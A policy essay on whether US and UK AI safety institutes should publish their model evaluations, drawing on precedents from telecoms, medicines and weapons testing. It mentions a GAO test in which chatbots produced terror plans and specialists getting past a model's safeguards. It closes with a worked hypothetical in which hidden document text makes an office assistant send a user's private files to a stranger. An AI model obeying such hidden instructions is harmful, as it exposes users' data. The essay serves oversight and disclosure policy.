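A report from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, shows how to separate a finding from its dangerous details. In spring 2026, GAO staff posed as ordinary users and tried to get Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok to produce terrorist plans, according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test*. Two of the models suggested a vehicle bomb and two suggested a drone attack on the electricity grid, each in less than 12 hours. Outside experts judged that the bombs would explode and that the grid attack would have an effect.

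GAO published these findings in November but did not disclose its prompts, the attack instructions or which model produced which plan. Readers still learned something about each model, because all four gave usable help. GAO ran only one test per model, and outsiders cannot repeat the tests without the prompts. It also used products already on sale, so it had no agreement with a developer to protect, but its subject was at least as dangerous as anything in CAISI's published reports.

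Britain is a closer comparison, since UK AISI tests many of the same American models as CAISI and has continued to publish. In July it published an analysis of open-weight models that included hacking results for GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, both identified by name. It then published the August report on its own failed test and the September report on GPT-6 Astra. It did not disclose its working jailbreaks or the American threshold.

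The British reports may still have done harm, because nobody would necessarily know if a criminal had picked a model after reading one. A defender of the halt could argue that Britain publishes too much, for instance by disclosing that its specialists needed only six hours to get past GPT-5.5's safeguards. But as long as Britain publishes, withholding US reports on the same American models protects few secrets and mostly leaves Americans to learn about them from a foreign government.

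The K3 assessment is the hardest evidence for defenders of a complete halt to explain. It includes the average hacking performance of the best American models with their safeguards off, which is close to the most sensitive general result that CAISI could report. The government published that in July, before it had finished the framework, so the danger of publication doesn't explain why CAISI was still withholding assessments in November. The Journal's sources had said the halt would last while officials implemented the order, but the order's deadline for the test and framework had passed on 1 August.

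## Judging whether confidential review deserves trust

American officials publish almost nothing about their tests of American models, and British officials publish a selection, so most people have to decide whether to rely on tests they can't read. In *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, the philosopher Onora O'Neill distinguishes trust, which is a response people give, from trustworthiness, which they have to judge first. A careless institute with a good press office might be widely trusted, while a careful one might be trusted very little because people distrust governments in general. More trust isn't always better, because a company that relied on a careless test might drop its own checks and end up less safe than if the government had tested nothing.

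Judging trustworthiness means judging honesty, competence and reliability, according to the British Academy's *Trust Trustworthiness Transparency*, an account of a session that O'Neill introduced. REF's *O'Neill 1*, a summary of her research, quotes her as writing that people need to judge others' trustworthiness "in specific matters". Someone might therefore have good reason to trust UK AISI to measure how well a model hacks, but much less reason to trust its work on biological weapons, about which it has published little.

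### What an outsider can check

Competence is the easiest quality to check, because parts of the tests are public. Outside experts can rerun the public test sets, inspect the software that UK AISI has released, and look for mistakes like those in the o1 report. They can also track the flaws that people find after launch. If hobbyists keep finding serious flaws within hours in models that an institute examined for weeks, its testers are probably missing things.

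Staff reputations are weaker evidence. Transformer reports that CAISI is widely thought to have some of the strongest technical talent in Washington, including Paul Christiano, who once led model alignment work at OpenAI. It also reports that the system cards for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models list several vulnerabilities found by UK AISI and none found by CAISI. CAISI's testers may have found less, or their findings may have been left out of the cards. The cards alone don't show that the testers are incompetent, since they did find serious flaws in ChatGPT Agent.

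An institute needs independence from both developers and ministers, and it can gain one at the expense of the other. Public funding frees institutes from relying on developers' fees, but it lets politicians set the budget. Hiring from AI companies brings in people who understand the models, but a tester may still have friends or shares at the company under test. Collin Burns's four days as CAISI's director raised both concerns. His earlier job at Anthropic was a reason to ask about his independence from that company. Transformer notes that people attributed his removal partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic. If they were right, his removal is a reason to ask about CAISI's independence from politicians.

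UK AISI's leaders are close to government too. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI, and in September 2025 a former chief AI officer of GCHQ became its interim director. These ties probably help the institute's warnings reach people who can act on them, but they also give ministers and intelligence officials easy ways to influence its work. Although outsiders can't hear what these officials say to the institute, they can find out who appoints and dismisses the director, who sets the budget, and what other jobs senior staff hold.

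One good sign of an institute's honesty is that it publishes results someone powerful would rather hide. UK AISI's September report on GPT-6 Astra embarrassed a developer, and its account of the hacking tests that went wrong in July embarrassed the institute itself. There is less evidence on whether it would publish results that embarrass ministers, such as a finding that a company the government had courted for investment had unusually weak safeguards. CAISI's reports on Chinese models may be accurate, but they are little evidence of such honesty because the administration had no obvious reason to suppress them.

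Even an honest and competent test achieves little if nobody acts on it. OpenAI's repairs to ChatGPT Agent show that a finding can change a product. Cases in which either institute's findings stopped or delayed a release are harder to find. Outsiders can look for visible effects, such as a filter added after a test, a postponed launch, or a second test showing that a repair worked.

None of these checks reveals the unpublished work. Someone would have to examine it on the public's behalf, with access to the results, drafts and staff, and report whether the published account was fair. The report could be general enough to avoid revealing any prompts. METR's planned review of UK AISI's July incident would do a small part of this. Nobody appears to have published a review of either institute's unpublished evaluations as a whole.

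### The case for testing in private

Confidential review can protect people who don't trust it or have never heard of it. If testers find a way to hijack an AI agent and the developer fixes the flaw before launch, a hospital using the agent is safer even if its managers never learn about the flaw. Announcing the flaw before it was fixed would put the hospital at risk.

Confidentiality also gives testers deeper access to the model. A developer that expected everything it shared to be published would have good reason to offer only the finished product. Under confidential terms, developers have supplied versions with reduced safeguards and private details of how their defences work. An academic who buys an ordinary account after launch may write a more open report, but will probably not be able to test the model as deeply.

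The argument for confidentiality is strongest when the subject is most dangerous. To find out whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, an expert may have to ask it for real help and record how far it gets. An institute that had to publish everything might avoid such tests, which could leave both the public and the government ignorant of the risk that worries them most.

Finally, without confidentiality there may be no test at all, because the institutes can't compel developers to take part. Some officials are also wary of burdening developers. White House advisers, including the investor David Sacks, warned that an overzealous testing process could slow deployment and hinder innovation, according to the Wall Street Journal's June story, carried by Hindustan Times. If a demand for full publication led even one major developer to withdraw, the public would lose both the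 report on its models and the fixes that resulted from testing.

This is a good reason to keep a test private while it is under way, but a weaker reason to keep every result private afterwards. By then the developer can't withdraw the access it gave, and a score can be published without exposing a working attack. A better reason is that publishing results might lead companies to refuse the next test, but that depends on whether they would.

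### Objections and replies

A tester who depends on a company's goodwill for access to its next model has reason to phrase a finding gently, drop a marginal one or accept a late version without complaint. The company needn't threaten anyone, and this pressure may leave no written record.

Defenders can reply that developers benefit too, since they get skilled testing at public expense, and that OpenAI defended CAISI in June. Harsh reports also haven't ended access. OpenAI let UK AISI test Astra after the institute's critical report on GPT-5.5, and Anthropic kept working with both institutes after their findings on Sonnet. These cases are good evidence that companies tolerate some criticism, but they involve only published criticism, so they can't show how much the institutes left out.

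A developer can make a product sound safer by announcing that a government tested it, but the announcement by itself is weak evidence of safety. The institutes don't pass or fail models, so a sentence like the one in o1's system card would read the same whether the test went well or badly. Readers can learn even less from the White House's voluntary review, because its rules are secret too.

It is reasonable to argue that a test with confidential results still improves a product if the developer acts on the findings, and that a developer willing to face outside testers is probably more careful than one that refuses. But these points support only the conclusion that someone outside the company has examined the model. A customer who sees only the developer's announcement also won't see the institutes' warnings against treating a test as a verdict on safety. Developers can still give readers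 something to judge when they cite a test, as OpenAI did in Astra's system card.

**Political control.** Analysts paraphrased in the Journal's story thought CAISI could share findings with the public because it was a civilian agency. They expected the sharing to stop if security agencies gained more control. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a policy group, told the AP in November that she hoped nonpartisan or bipartisan experts would make such policy.

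In a precedent from public health, political appointees held back three bird flu studies from the weekly journal of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in early 2025, according to CBS News' *Trump officials exerting unprecedented control over CDC scientific journal*. Health officials told the broadcaster that the administration had ordered research on wildfires instead, days after President Trump criticised the governor of California's handling of fires. Government spokespeople did not immediately comment.

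The CDC's journal faced political interference even though it was public, so openness alone doesn't prevent it. The interference was easier to notice because the journal came out every week and had been independent for decades. CAISI had no comparable schedule, so if officials had blocked one of its assessments before June, readers would not have seen a gap in publication.

Staff might not report problems either. The Government Accountability Office found that employees at three health agencies had seen what they considered political interference but hadn't reported it, partly because they feared retaliation and partly because they didn't know how. The agencies recorded no formal reports of it between 2010 and 2021, according to Axios' *Political interference underreported at federal health agencies, watchdog says*. A lack of complaints at CAISI would therefore be weak evidence that nothing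 had gone wrong.

Defenders of closer political supervision argue that elected governments are responsible for national security, and that ministers may legitimately decide testers should spend their time on hacking and not on bias. Closeness to power needn't silence testers either, since UK AISI has published criticism of developers from the centre of British government. This is a good argument for letting ministers choose what an institute tests, but it doesn't justify letting them change what a test found. A reader who sees only the final report can't tell whether ministers chose the tests or changed the findings.

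### How selection can mislead

Even without a developer's veto, an institute's choice of which results to publish can make a set of accurate reports misleading. Suppose an institute carries out 40 evaluations, of which 4 are alarming and 36 reassuring, and publishes 90% of the reassuring results and 20% of the alarming ones. These figures are invented. The fractions in the table are averages over many such sets of 40.

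| | Alarming | Reassuring | Alarming share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All evaluations | 4 | 36 | 10% |
| Published | 0.8 | 32.4 | 2.4% |
| Unpublished | 3.2 | 3.6 | 47% |

One in ten results is alarming, but only about one in 40 of the published results is. If the institute decides on each result separately, there is also a 41% chance that it publishes none of the four alarming ones (0.8⁴).

The distortion depends on the ratio between the two publication rates, not on how much the institute publishes overall. If it published 9% of its reassuring results and 2% of its alarming ones, alarming results would still make up 2.4% of what it published, on average, though it would publish only three or four reports. An institute that published a random tenth of its work would give a less distorted picture, on average, than one that published most of it selectively.

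Selective publication can also exaggerate danger. Alarming findings attract attention and may help an institute defend its budget. If the institute in the example published 90% of its alarming results and 20% of its reassuring ones, a third of the published results would be alarming. UK AISI's many published accounts of broken safeguards show that it doesn't suppress all bad news. But readers can't tell whether any selection exaggerates or understates the danger, because they don't know the unpublished results.

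The clearest evidence would be a complete list of evaluations, with each result classed as alarming or reassuring before anyone decided whether to publish it. Readers could then compare how often each kind was published. If results were classed later, an official who wanted to suppress an alarming one could label it reassuring. The list would also need dates, since an institute could publish every alarming result but only after customers had stopped using the model.

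A difference in rates wouldn't prove bad faith, because alarming results may contain more dangerous detail and the institute may be waiting for a repair. A reviewer with full access could check whether those reasons apply. In the example, about seven evaluations stay unpublished, and about three of them are alarming. A reviewer who read three of the seven at random would have an 89% chance of finding at least one alarming result, and could then ask why it was still secret.

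People without that access have to rely on cruder evidence. They could compare early drafts with final reports if a court or legislature obtained them, or test models after release to see whether those with no published government report turned out worse than the others. Withheld findings also sometimes get out by accident. During the bird flu dispute, a technical fault briefly put a table from one of the withheld studies online. Such an accident can confirm that a particular finding exists, but it doesn't show how many others officials have held back.

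### Whom the public trusts to test AI

Four American surveys from 2025 and 2026 cover closely related subjects. *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* (Vigers and Lall) reports a 2025 Gallup survey on who should test AI systems for safety before release. Anthropic (2026), which has an interest in the answers, used YouGov's panel to ask whom people trust to make decisions about AI. The policy group AIPI asked likely voters about government experts testing models before release (*AI Toplines*, 2026). Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026) included a question about the safety of a model then in dispute between Anthropic and the government.

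| Survey | Sample | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vigers and Lall, 2025 | Nationally representative US adults | Who should conduct safety tests before release? (paraphrased) | Independent experts 72%; government 48%; each company 37% |
| Anthropic, November–December 2025 | 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over | Whom do you trust to make decisions about how AI is developed and used? (paraphrased) | Independent experts 43%; federal government 20%; AI companies 15% |
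| AIPI, 10–11 June 2026 | 1,007 likely US voters | "Do you support or oppose government safety testing on AI models?" | Support 59%; oppose 23%; not sure 18% |
| Verasight, 18–19 June 2026 | 1,690 US adults | "who do you trust more to determine whether the model is safe?" | US government 30%; Anthropic 14%; not familiar enough 56% |

A survey about AI testing in general does not measure trust in these institutes. None of the questions in the table mentions UK AISI or CAISI, and a person could support government testing while distrusting the office that does it. All the respondents were American, so the answers don't show what British people think of their own institute.

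The wording also makes the numbers hard to compare. Gallup asked who should run tests, not whom people trust, and its percentages add up to more than 100 because respondents could choose more than one tester. Independent experts came first in the Gallup and Anthropic surveys, and also in Fathom's *Insights Report 2025* (2025), where they led the federal government by 56% to 35% on a question about governing AI. But UK AISI is a government body that employs technical experts, so respondents might put it in either category.

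AIPI's question described the existing arrangement between the government and AI companies, listed dangers such as bioweapons and nuclear attacks, and then gave arguments for and against testing. More Republicans (65%) than Democrats (56%) supported the testing. When AIPI asked whether review should be required or voluntary, 65% of all respondents preferred a requirement and 22% a voluntary system, with Democrats keener on a requirement than Republicans. Democrats may have liked the idea of review but had less confidence in the administration running it. A March 2025 Pew survey, cited by The Next Web (2026), is consistent with this, since 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats had at least some trust in the United States to regulate AI.

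Verasight ran its survey while the Commerce Department's restrictions on Anthropic's models were in force. *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (Verasight, 2026) emphasises that Americans trusted the government twice as much as Anthropic to judge the model. That is correct, but most respondents felt they didn't know enough to answer.

In the same survey, 89% supported making companies publish the safety test results for their most powerful systems. Verasight appears to have offered no "not sure" option on that question, so the figure probably includes people with no firm view. The question was also about a rule for companies, not what a government institute should publish about its own work.

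### Whether openness raises trust

Research on other public bodies offers modest support for the idea that officials can win more trust by publishing more. *Can Sunlight Disperse Mistrust?*, a meta-analysis, combined 436 results from 49 studies of transparency and trust in government. The average effect was positive but small, at 0.13.

Some of the apparent benefit may come from how researchers measured it. In a thesis reviewing the field, Ripamonti notes that many observational studies take their measures of transparency and trust from the same source. For example, someone who already likes the government may rate it highly on both in the same survey. Experiments avoid this problem by giving different people different information, and Ripamonti found their results more ambiguous.

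*Transparency and trust* reports three experiments on online disclosure, in which transparency did not raise trust in a government organisation. It could lower trust if people were disappointed by how open the organisation was. An institute that promises to publish "where possible" and then rarely does may lose trust in the same way.

The effect also varies between people. In *Transparency and Trust in Government*, an online experiment, low transparency made participants who knew little about the subject see the organisation as less competent. Among these participants, high transparency made the organisation seem more benevolent to those inclined to distrust government, but not to those inclined to trust it. Few people know much about AI testing, so if these results carry over, brief and partial reports might make an institute look less competent, while fuller ones might persuade some sceptics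 of its good intentions.

A right to request records doesn't seem to reassure people either. For *Latent transparency and trust in government*, researchers gave some American adults general information about the Freedom of Information Act or open government data. Learning about the Act made no difference to trust in agencies or slightly lowered it, although the researchers had expected trust to rise once people knew they could look at the records.

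None of these studies concerned an AI testing institute. Lower trust also isn't always a bad outcome. Someone who read UK AISI's account of its July incident might reasonably trust its safety procedures less and its honesty more, and a single question about trust wouldn't distinguish the two.

Publication may do more good by changing how public bodies behave than by building trust. *25 Years of Transparency Research* (Cucciniello et al., 2017) reviewed 187 publications from 1990 to 2015 and concluded that transparency was less effective at creating trust than at increasing participation, improving financial management and reducing corruption. An institute that expected outsiders to check its arithmetic would have more reason to get it right, even if most of the public never read the report.

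## Writing terms that the public can check

An access agreement can require an institute to publish facts that outsiders can check, such as the date of a test or the reason for a deletion, even if most of the findings stay secret. Governments have tried something similar with telecoms equipment, medicines and weapons. In each field, officials published informative reports on products whose makers had secrets to protect, but later suspended or stopped publication.

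### Huawei's equipment in British networks

In 2010 the Chinese company Huawei opened a centre in Banbury, Oxfordshire, to look for security flaws in the equipment it sold to British telecoms companies. Huawei owned the centre, but its staff needed the same security clearance as intelligence officers. From 2014 an Oversight Board checked that the centre was competent and independent of Huawei's headquarters. A senior British cybersecurity official chaired the board, and a Huawei executive was deputy chair. The board worked by consensus, but GCHQ made the final decision if members disagreed, according to the terms of reference in the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2021* (2021).

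Board members could not disclose information without its owner's written consent, and the yearly audit of the centre's independence was confidential. The consent rule did not restrict the board's annual report to the National Security Adviser, who chose its other recipients. Huawei therefore could not veto the report's publication, but the government did not have to publish it.

The board nevertheless published some unwelcome findings. The HCSEC Oversight Board's *2016 Annual Report* (2016) concluded that the risks to national security had been "sufficiently mitigated". The board's *Annual Report 2018* (2018) gave "only limited assurance" of this. One reason was that Huawei could not reliably rebuild its products' software from the source code it had given the centre, so the centre could examine the code but could not confirm that British networks were running the same program. AI testers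 have a similar problem when a developer might change a model between the test and the launch.

The board repeated its warning in a 2019 report but did not blame Chinese state interference for the defects, as Li and Soo reported in the South China Morning Post. The law firm Skadden, in *UK Government Issues Report on Huawei* (2019), called the board's report the most detailed public statement of such concerns by any national government to date.

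The HCSEC Oversight Board also wrote about weaknesses that had not yet been fixed. Huawei's products relied on an old operating system that went out of mainstream support in 2020. In its 2021 report, the board disclosed that about a quarter of the affected circuit boards still needed work and that a "national-scale risk" remained, but it did not name the operating system or explain how to attack it.

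Huawei fixed every vulnerability the centre reported in 2020, but the board saw no overall improvement in Huawei's engineering quality. Publication of the board's reports then stopped. City AM's *Dorries blamed as Huawei watchdog report goes unpublished for two years*, citing the Telegraph, attributes the decision to Nadine Dorries, then the culture secretary. The responsible department did not immediately comment.

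### Medicines and commercial secrets

The European Medicines Agency (EMA), which assesses medicines for sale across the European Union, has a stricter rule on deletions. Since October 2016 it has published the clinical reports that companies submit with their applications. The agency's *Clinical data publication* explains that the policy applies whatever the application's outcome, so a company can't keep its trials secret by withdrawing an application that is going badly.

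The agency presumes that clinical data are not commercially confidential. A company that wants to delete a passage must justify doing so, and a labelled black box marks each deletion the agency accepts. Patients' personal details are also removed, under a separate label.

In the first year, companies proposed 454 commercial deletions and the European Medicines Agency accepted 24% of them, according to its *Clinical data publication (Policy 0070) report Oct 2016-Oct 2017* (2018). Of the 1.3 million pages published, 134 contained a commercial deletion. The agency most often refused a deletion because the company had not justified it properly, and next most often because the information was already public. It accepted deletions covering laboratory methods, manufacturing details and future plans. Commercial deletions were also rare for Covid-19 medicines, with Quigley (2023), in *Policy 0070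 relaunch*, counting 21 pages that contained them across 46 applications.

These companies evidently asked for much more secrecy than they could justify when someone checked. An AI developer might be able to justify more secrecy than they could, because a report on a model's safeguards can contain working attacks, and clinical reports contain nothing closely comparable.

The published reports are useful to outsiders. *Reporting of harms in oncological clinical study reports* found that every clinical report on the cancer trials it examined gave the number of patients who had suffered a serious adverse event, while journal articles gave it for only 16 of the 32 trials that had them. In *European Medicines Agency Policy 0070*, academics who had used such reports, obtained before the policy began, said their analyses would have been impossible without them.

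However, the reports came out late. The agency aimed to publish within 60 days of the final decision on a medicine, but the study of cancer trials found a median delay of 1.21 years. In December 2018 the agency suspended publication under its business continuity plans, and later made an exception for Covid-19 medicines. It resumed publication for other new medicines in September 2023, with no plan to request the data for those approved during the suspension. Readers also can't see why the agency accepted a deletion, because it doesn't publish its rulings, according to the European Medicines Agency's *Clinical Data Publication (CDP) Questions and Answers (Q&As)* (2025).

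The agency has leverage that the AI institutes lack, because a company needs authorisation to sell its medicine and so has to accept publication. An AI developer can launch a model without any government test.

### Weapons reports behind a login

The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation reviews new weapons independently of the officials who buy them. In 1986 Congress made the office responsible for live-fire testing, after Army officials allegedly misled lawmakers about the Bradley armoured vehicle. The office keeps classified details out of its public reports, but the law requires it to post its annual reports to Congress online. Lawmakers have used these annual reports in funding decisions.

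In 2026 the office moved the whole collection behind a login that requires a Defense Department identity card, Military Times reported. This included reports that had been public for years. An official told Federal News Network that foreign adversaries could use AI tools to build detailed profiles of the military's weaknesses. That worry is reasonable for new reports, since many harmless facts can add up to a dangerous one, but it is a poor reason to remove old reports that adversaries have had years to copy.

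The Defense Secretary had already ordered cuts that reduced the office's staff by about 74% and its budget by nearly 80%. Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross wrote to him demanding an explanation by 26 August. Even a statutory duty to publish can fail if officials ignore it and nobody enforces it. An AI institute could reduce this risk by depositing each report with a library or legislature, so that the government could not remove every official copy.

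### A register and a deadline

A public register would list every test, whether or not a report followed. The institute would create an entry when it received access to a model and record the model version, the dates, the subjects tested and whether testers had a reduced-safeguard version. Until the model was released, readers would see only an entry number.

The institute could also publish a "hash" of each sealed entry, a short code computed from the text. If anyone later changed the entry, its code would no longer match the published one. The institute would have to include a long random number in the entry, or outsiders could compute the codes for likely entries and look for a match. For a model that never launched, the institute could open the entry after two years, without the name if necessary.

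Rivals could infer from a new entry in the register that one of a handful of developers had a model in testing. Adding entries in quarterly batches would hide the timing. The institute could no longer quietly drop an awkward test, which is much of the register's value to everyone else. The main danger for the public is mistaking an entry for approval of the model, so each entry should carry a warning that the institute doesn't approve models.

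A fixed deadline for publishing reports, such as 30 days after release, would prevent delays. The institutes have published that quickly without being required to, taking 28 days for Sonnet and 25 for Astra. The agreement would have to define release as the first use by any outside customer. Otherwise the deadline might not apply to an "experimental" version that thousands of people were already using.

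The developer might then face a critical report during its launch campaign. Testers might have to finish the report when they should be testing the next model, and a small institute could make mistakes or, like the EMA, miss the deadline. To limit this, the agreement could require the scores and methods by day 30 and allow the longer analysis to follow.

Publishing a report on time could also harm the public if it exposed an unfixed flaw. The agreement therefore needs an exception that allows only the dangerous passage to be withheld and that expires after another 30 days unless a named official renews it. The register would show every renewal.

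### Comments and deletions

The terms could give the developer ten working days to correct errors and object, without giving it a veto. The institute would then decide what to publish and print any remaining objections with the report. Readers would wait up to two weeks longer but would see both sides of a dispute. The institute would risk losing access to the developer's next model.

The Huawei board gave the company more than a right to comment, and its members still unanimously agreed on the critical reports of 2018 and 2021. But Huawei wanted to keep selling equipment in Britain, where the government could exclude it. An AI developer has less to lose by falling out with an institute.

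Private testers want similar protection. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of outside testing organisations, has a standard that covers testers' access, independence and transparency. A government could write comparable minimum terms into its own agreements.

A rule requiring a reason for every deletion would work best with a short list of permitted reasons, such as trade secrets, working attacks, national security and personal data. Each deletion would be marked with its reason and the date when the institute would review it. The developer would have to explain what harm publishing each passage would cause, and the institute would have to check the explanation. This work should be manageable, since an institute publishes far fewer pages than the European Medicines Agency.

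The label on a deletion can itself reveal a secret. Marking a deletion "national security" in a passage on a particular virus would suggest that the model could provide dangerous information about it. The institute could list such deletions together at the end, without showing where each one came from.

The agreement should also prevent a dispute over one paragraph from delaying the whole report. If a company asks a court to block disclosure, the European Medicines Agency publishes a version with the disputed passages redacted and replaces it after the court rules on that request.

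### A committee that can read everything

Some findings will stay too dangerous to publish, but legislators with access to secret material could read the full report and tell the public whether the published version was fair. Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee already examines the intelligence agencies in this way. Under the procedure in its *Annual Report 2022–2023* (2023), an agency that wants a passage deleted must show how publishing it would damage the agency's work. If the committee rejects the request and the agency still expects serious damage to national security, the head of the agency must argue the case in person, which should discourage trivial requests. The report then goes to the Prime Minister before the public sees it.

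The developer's secrets could leak from one more place, and testers would have to spend time briefing the committee. The public would depend on politicians who might not understand a model's score on a hacking test, or might treat a company they favoured too leniently. The committee would therefore need its own technical staff.

Ordinary parliamentary committees can't easily take on this work because they lack security-cleared staff, secure storage and suitable meeting rooms, as the Intelligence and Security Committee (2021) pointed out. But that committee complained in its *ISC Annual Report 2021–2022 Press release* (2022) that agencies kept missing its deadlines and could no longer blame the pandemic. It oversaw seven organisations at the time, before UK AISI existed, so its remit would probably have to expand to cover the institute. In the United States, the intelligence committees of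 the House and Senate already handle classified material.

### When access is refused or cut short

An agreement could require the institute to announce when a developer refuses access, provides it late or ends it early. This requirement should also cover delays requested by another part of government. The public learned that UK AISI lacked access to Claude Mythos 5.1 from its director's testimony to a parliamentary committee in September 2026, not from a required announcement.

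The Huawei board disclosed problems of this type in its 2021 report. Six of nine hardware deliveries to the centre had been late, and a contractual matter had limited officials' freedom to choose which products to examine. The board added that the late deliveries had not harmed the centre's work, which kept readers from overestimating their effect.

An innocent technical fault could make a developer look evasive, so the notice should include the developer's explanation. Publishing the notice might also damage a relationship the institute needs, and the public might assume that every delay hides a dangerous model. If a company refuses access before signing anything, the institute has no contractual duty to keep the refusal secret and could announce it without a new clause. The clause matters more when access begins under a confidentiality agreement and then stops.

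### Proposals from governments and outsiders

The public could not enforce these promises if they appeared only in a non-binding memorandum. Legislation could make them enforceable by the public, and Narayan has left that option open for Britain. According to eWeek, he told Parliament on 8 July 2026 that UK AISI already received early access to recent core models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI. eWeek noted that a law would have to specify whether a test covers only the model or also an agent with tools, passwords and permission to act.

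Compulsory testing would not by itself make the results public. Parliament could require developers to hand over their models and still let ministers keep every finding secret. It could instead leave testing voluntary but require UK AISI to keep a public register, which would be easier on developers and give the public more information.

Liu's *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), published by the Federation of American Scientists, proposes changes to the US framework set up by Executive Order 14409. She objects that the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard for covered models and decides which models meet it. She wants the Defense Department to appoint federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as outside assessors, though cleared agencies would keep the final decision. NIST would publish criteria for becoming a "trusted partner"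 with early access to covered models.

The research centres already have secure buildings and suitable staff. They depend on government sponsors rather than AI developers for money, so they would be better placed to catch technical errors than to resist political pressure. Publishing the criteria for trusted partners would probably help the public more directly, because a rejected company could then show that it met them.

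Of these ideas, the United States has gone furthest with external auditors. Under the White House accord of September 2026, six companies promised internal controls, a team to run them, an external auditor and an independent board committee. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) describes the one-page accord as voluntary, with only a suggestion that turning it into law might make sense "over time". CNA reported that at the 3 December meeting the companies agreed to hire the auditors and announce a process for implementing the controls by the end of the year, and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027.

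The auditors will check whether a company's controls, monitoring and detection work. They could confirm that these work without measuring how dangerous the model is. They will report to the board committee, and neither account of the accord mentions a duty to publish their findings. Each company will also hire its own auditor, whereas the British government paid for the audit of Huawei's centre, and the chair and deputy chair of the centre's oversight board both had to approve the auditor. The oversight board also published a summary of the faults, which the accord's signatories could do without waiting for a law.

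State laws may tighten the arrangement. According to Crowell & Moring, Illinois has safety audits, and new California laws set up a process for validating AI auditors. Congress is considering the FRONTIER Act, which includes independent outside evaluation.

### One unfixed flaw, published in three stages

Suppose an institute tests a model called Heron from 2 to 23 March. On 12 March it warns the developer that text hidden in a document can make Heron, working as an office assistant, send a user's private files to a stranger. The attack works in 34 of 50 attempts. The developer can't retrain the model before launch, but it adds a filter that cuts successful attacks to 11 of 50. It releases Heron on 1 April and completes a proper fix on 20 June.

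| | Release day, 1 April | After 30 days, 1 May | After the fix and retest, 27 June |
|---|---|---|---|
| The test | Dates, model version and type of access | Methods, number of attempts and scores | Date and results of the retest |
| The flaw | One serious flaw remains: hidden text can misdirect the assistant | Success rates with and without the filter | How the attack worked and how the developer fixed it |
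| Advice to customers | Keep private files out of Heron's reach when it opens outside documents | Same, because the filter doesn't stop every attack | Which versions contain the fix |
| Developer's response | A short statement | Comments and any objections | An account of why the fix took 100 days |
| Still withheld | Scores and attack details | Attack details, marked "working attack", for review on 31 May | Any variants that still work |

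The notice on release day is the hardest to justify, because attackers can learn from it where to look. But hidden-text attacks on AI agents are already well known, and customers can avoid most of the danger by following the advice. If the flaw instead let people get help with a biological weapon, customers could do little about it, so the institute should disclose on release day only that a serious finding is unresolved, and give the details to the cleared committee.

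Customers need the success rates by 1 May. If the developer announced only that it had added a filter, many of them would assume the problem was solved, even though the attack still worked 22% of the time. The committee receives the complete report the same day. On 31 May, a named official renews the deletion for another 30 days, and the renewal appears in the register.

In June the institute tries the original attack another 50 times, along with variants it never showed the developer. If the original fails every time, its true success rate could still be as high as about 6%, at 95% confidence, so the institute should publish the number of attempts and not just declare the flaw fixed. If some variants still work, the institute can explain the original attack only if doing so wouldn't reveal them.

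If the developer had never fixed Heron, the register would show repeated renewals, and customers could decide whether to keep using the model. If Heron were an open-weight model, the fix wouldn't reach copies already downloaded. The institute would have to keep the working attack secret for as long as many people used the old version, but it could publish everything else in June.
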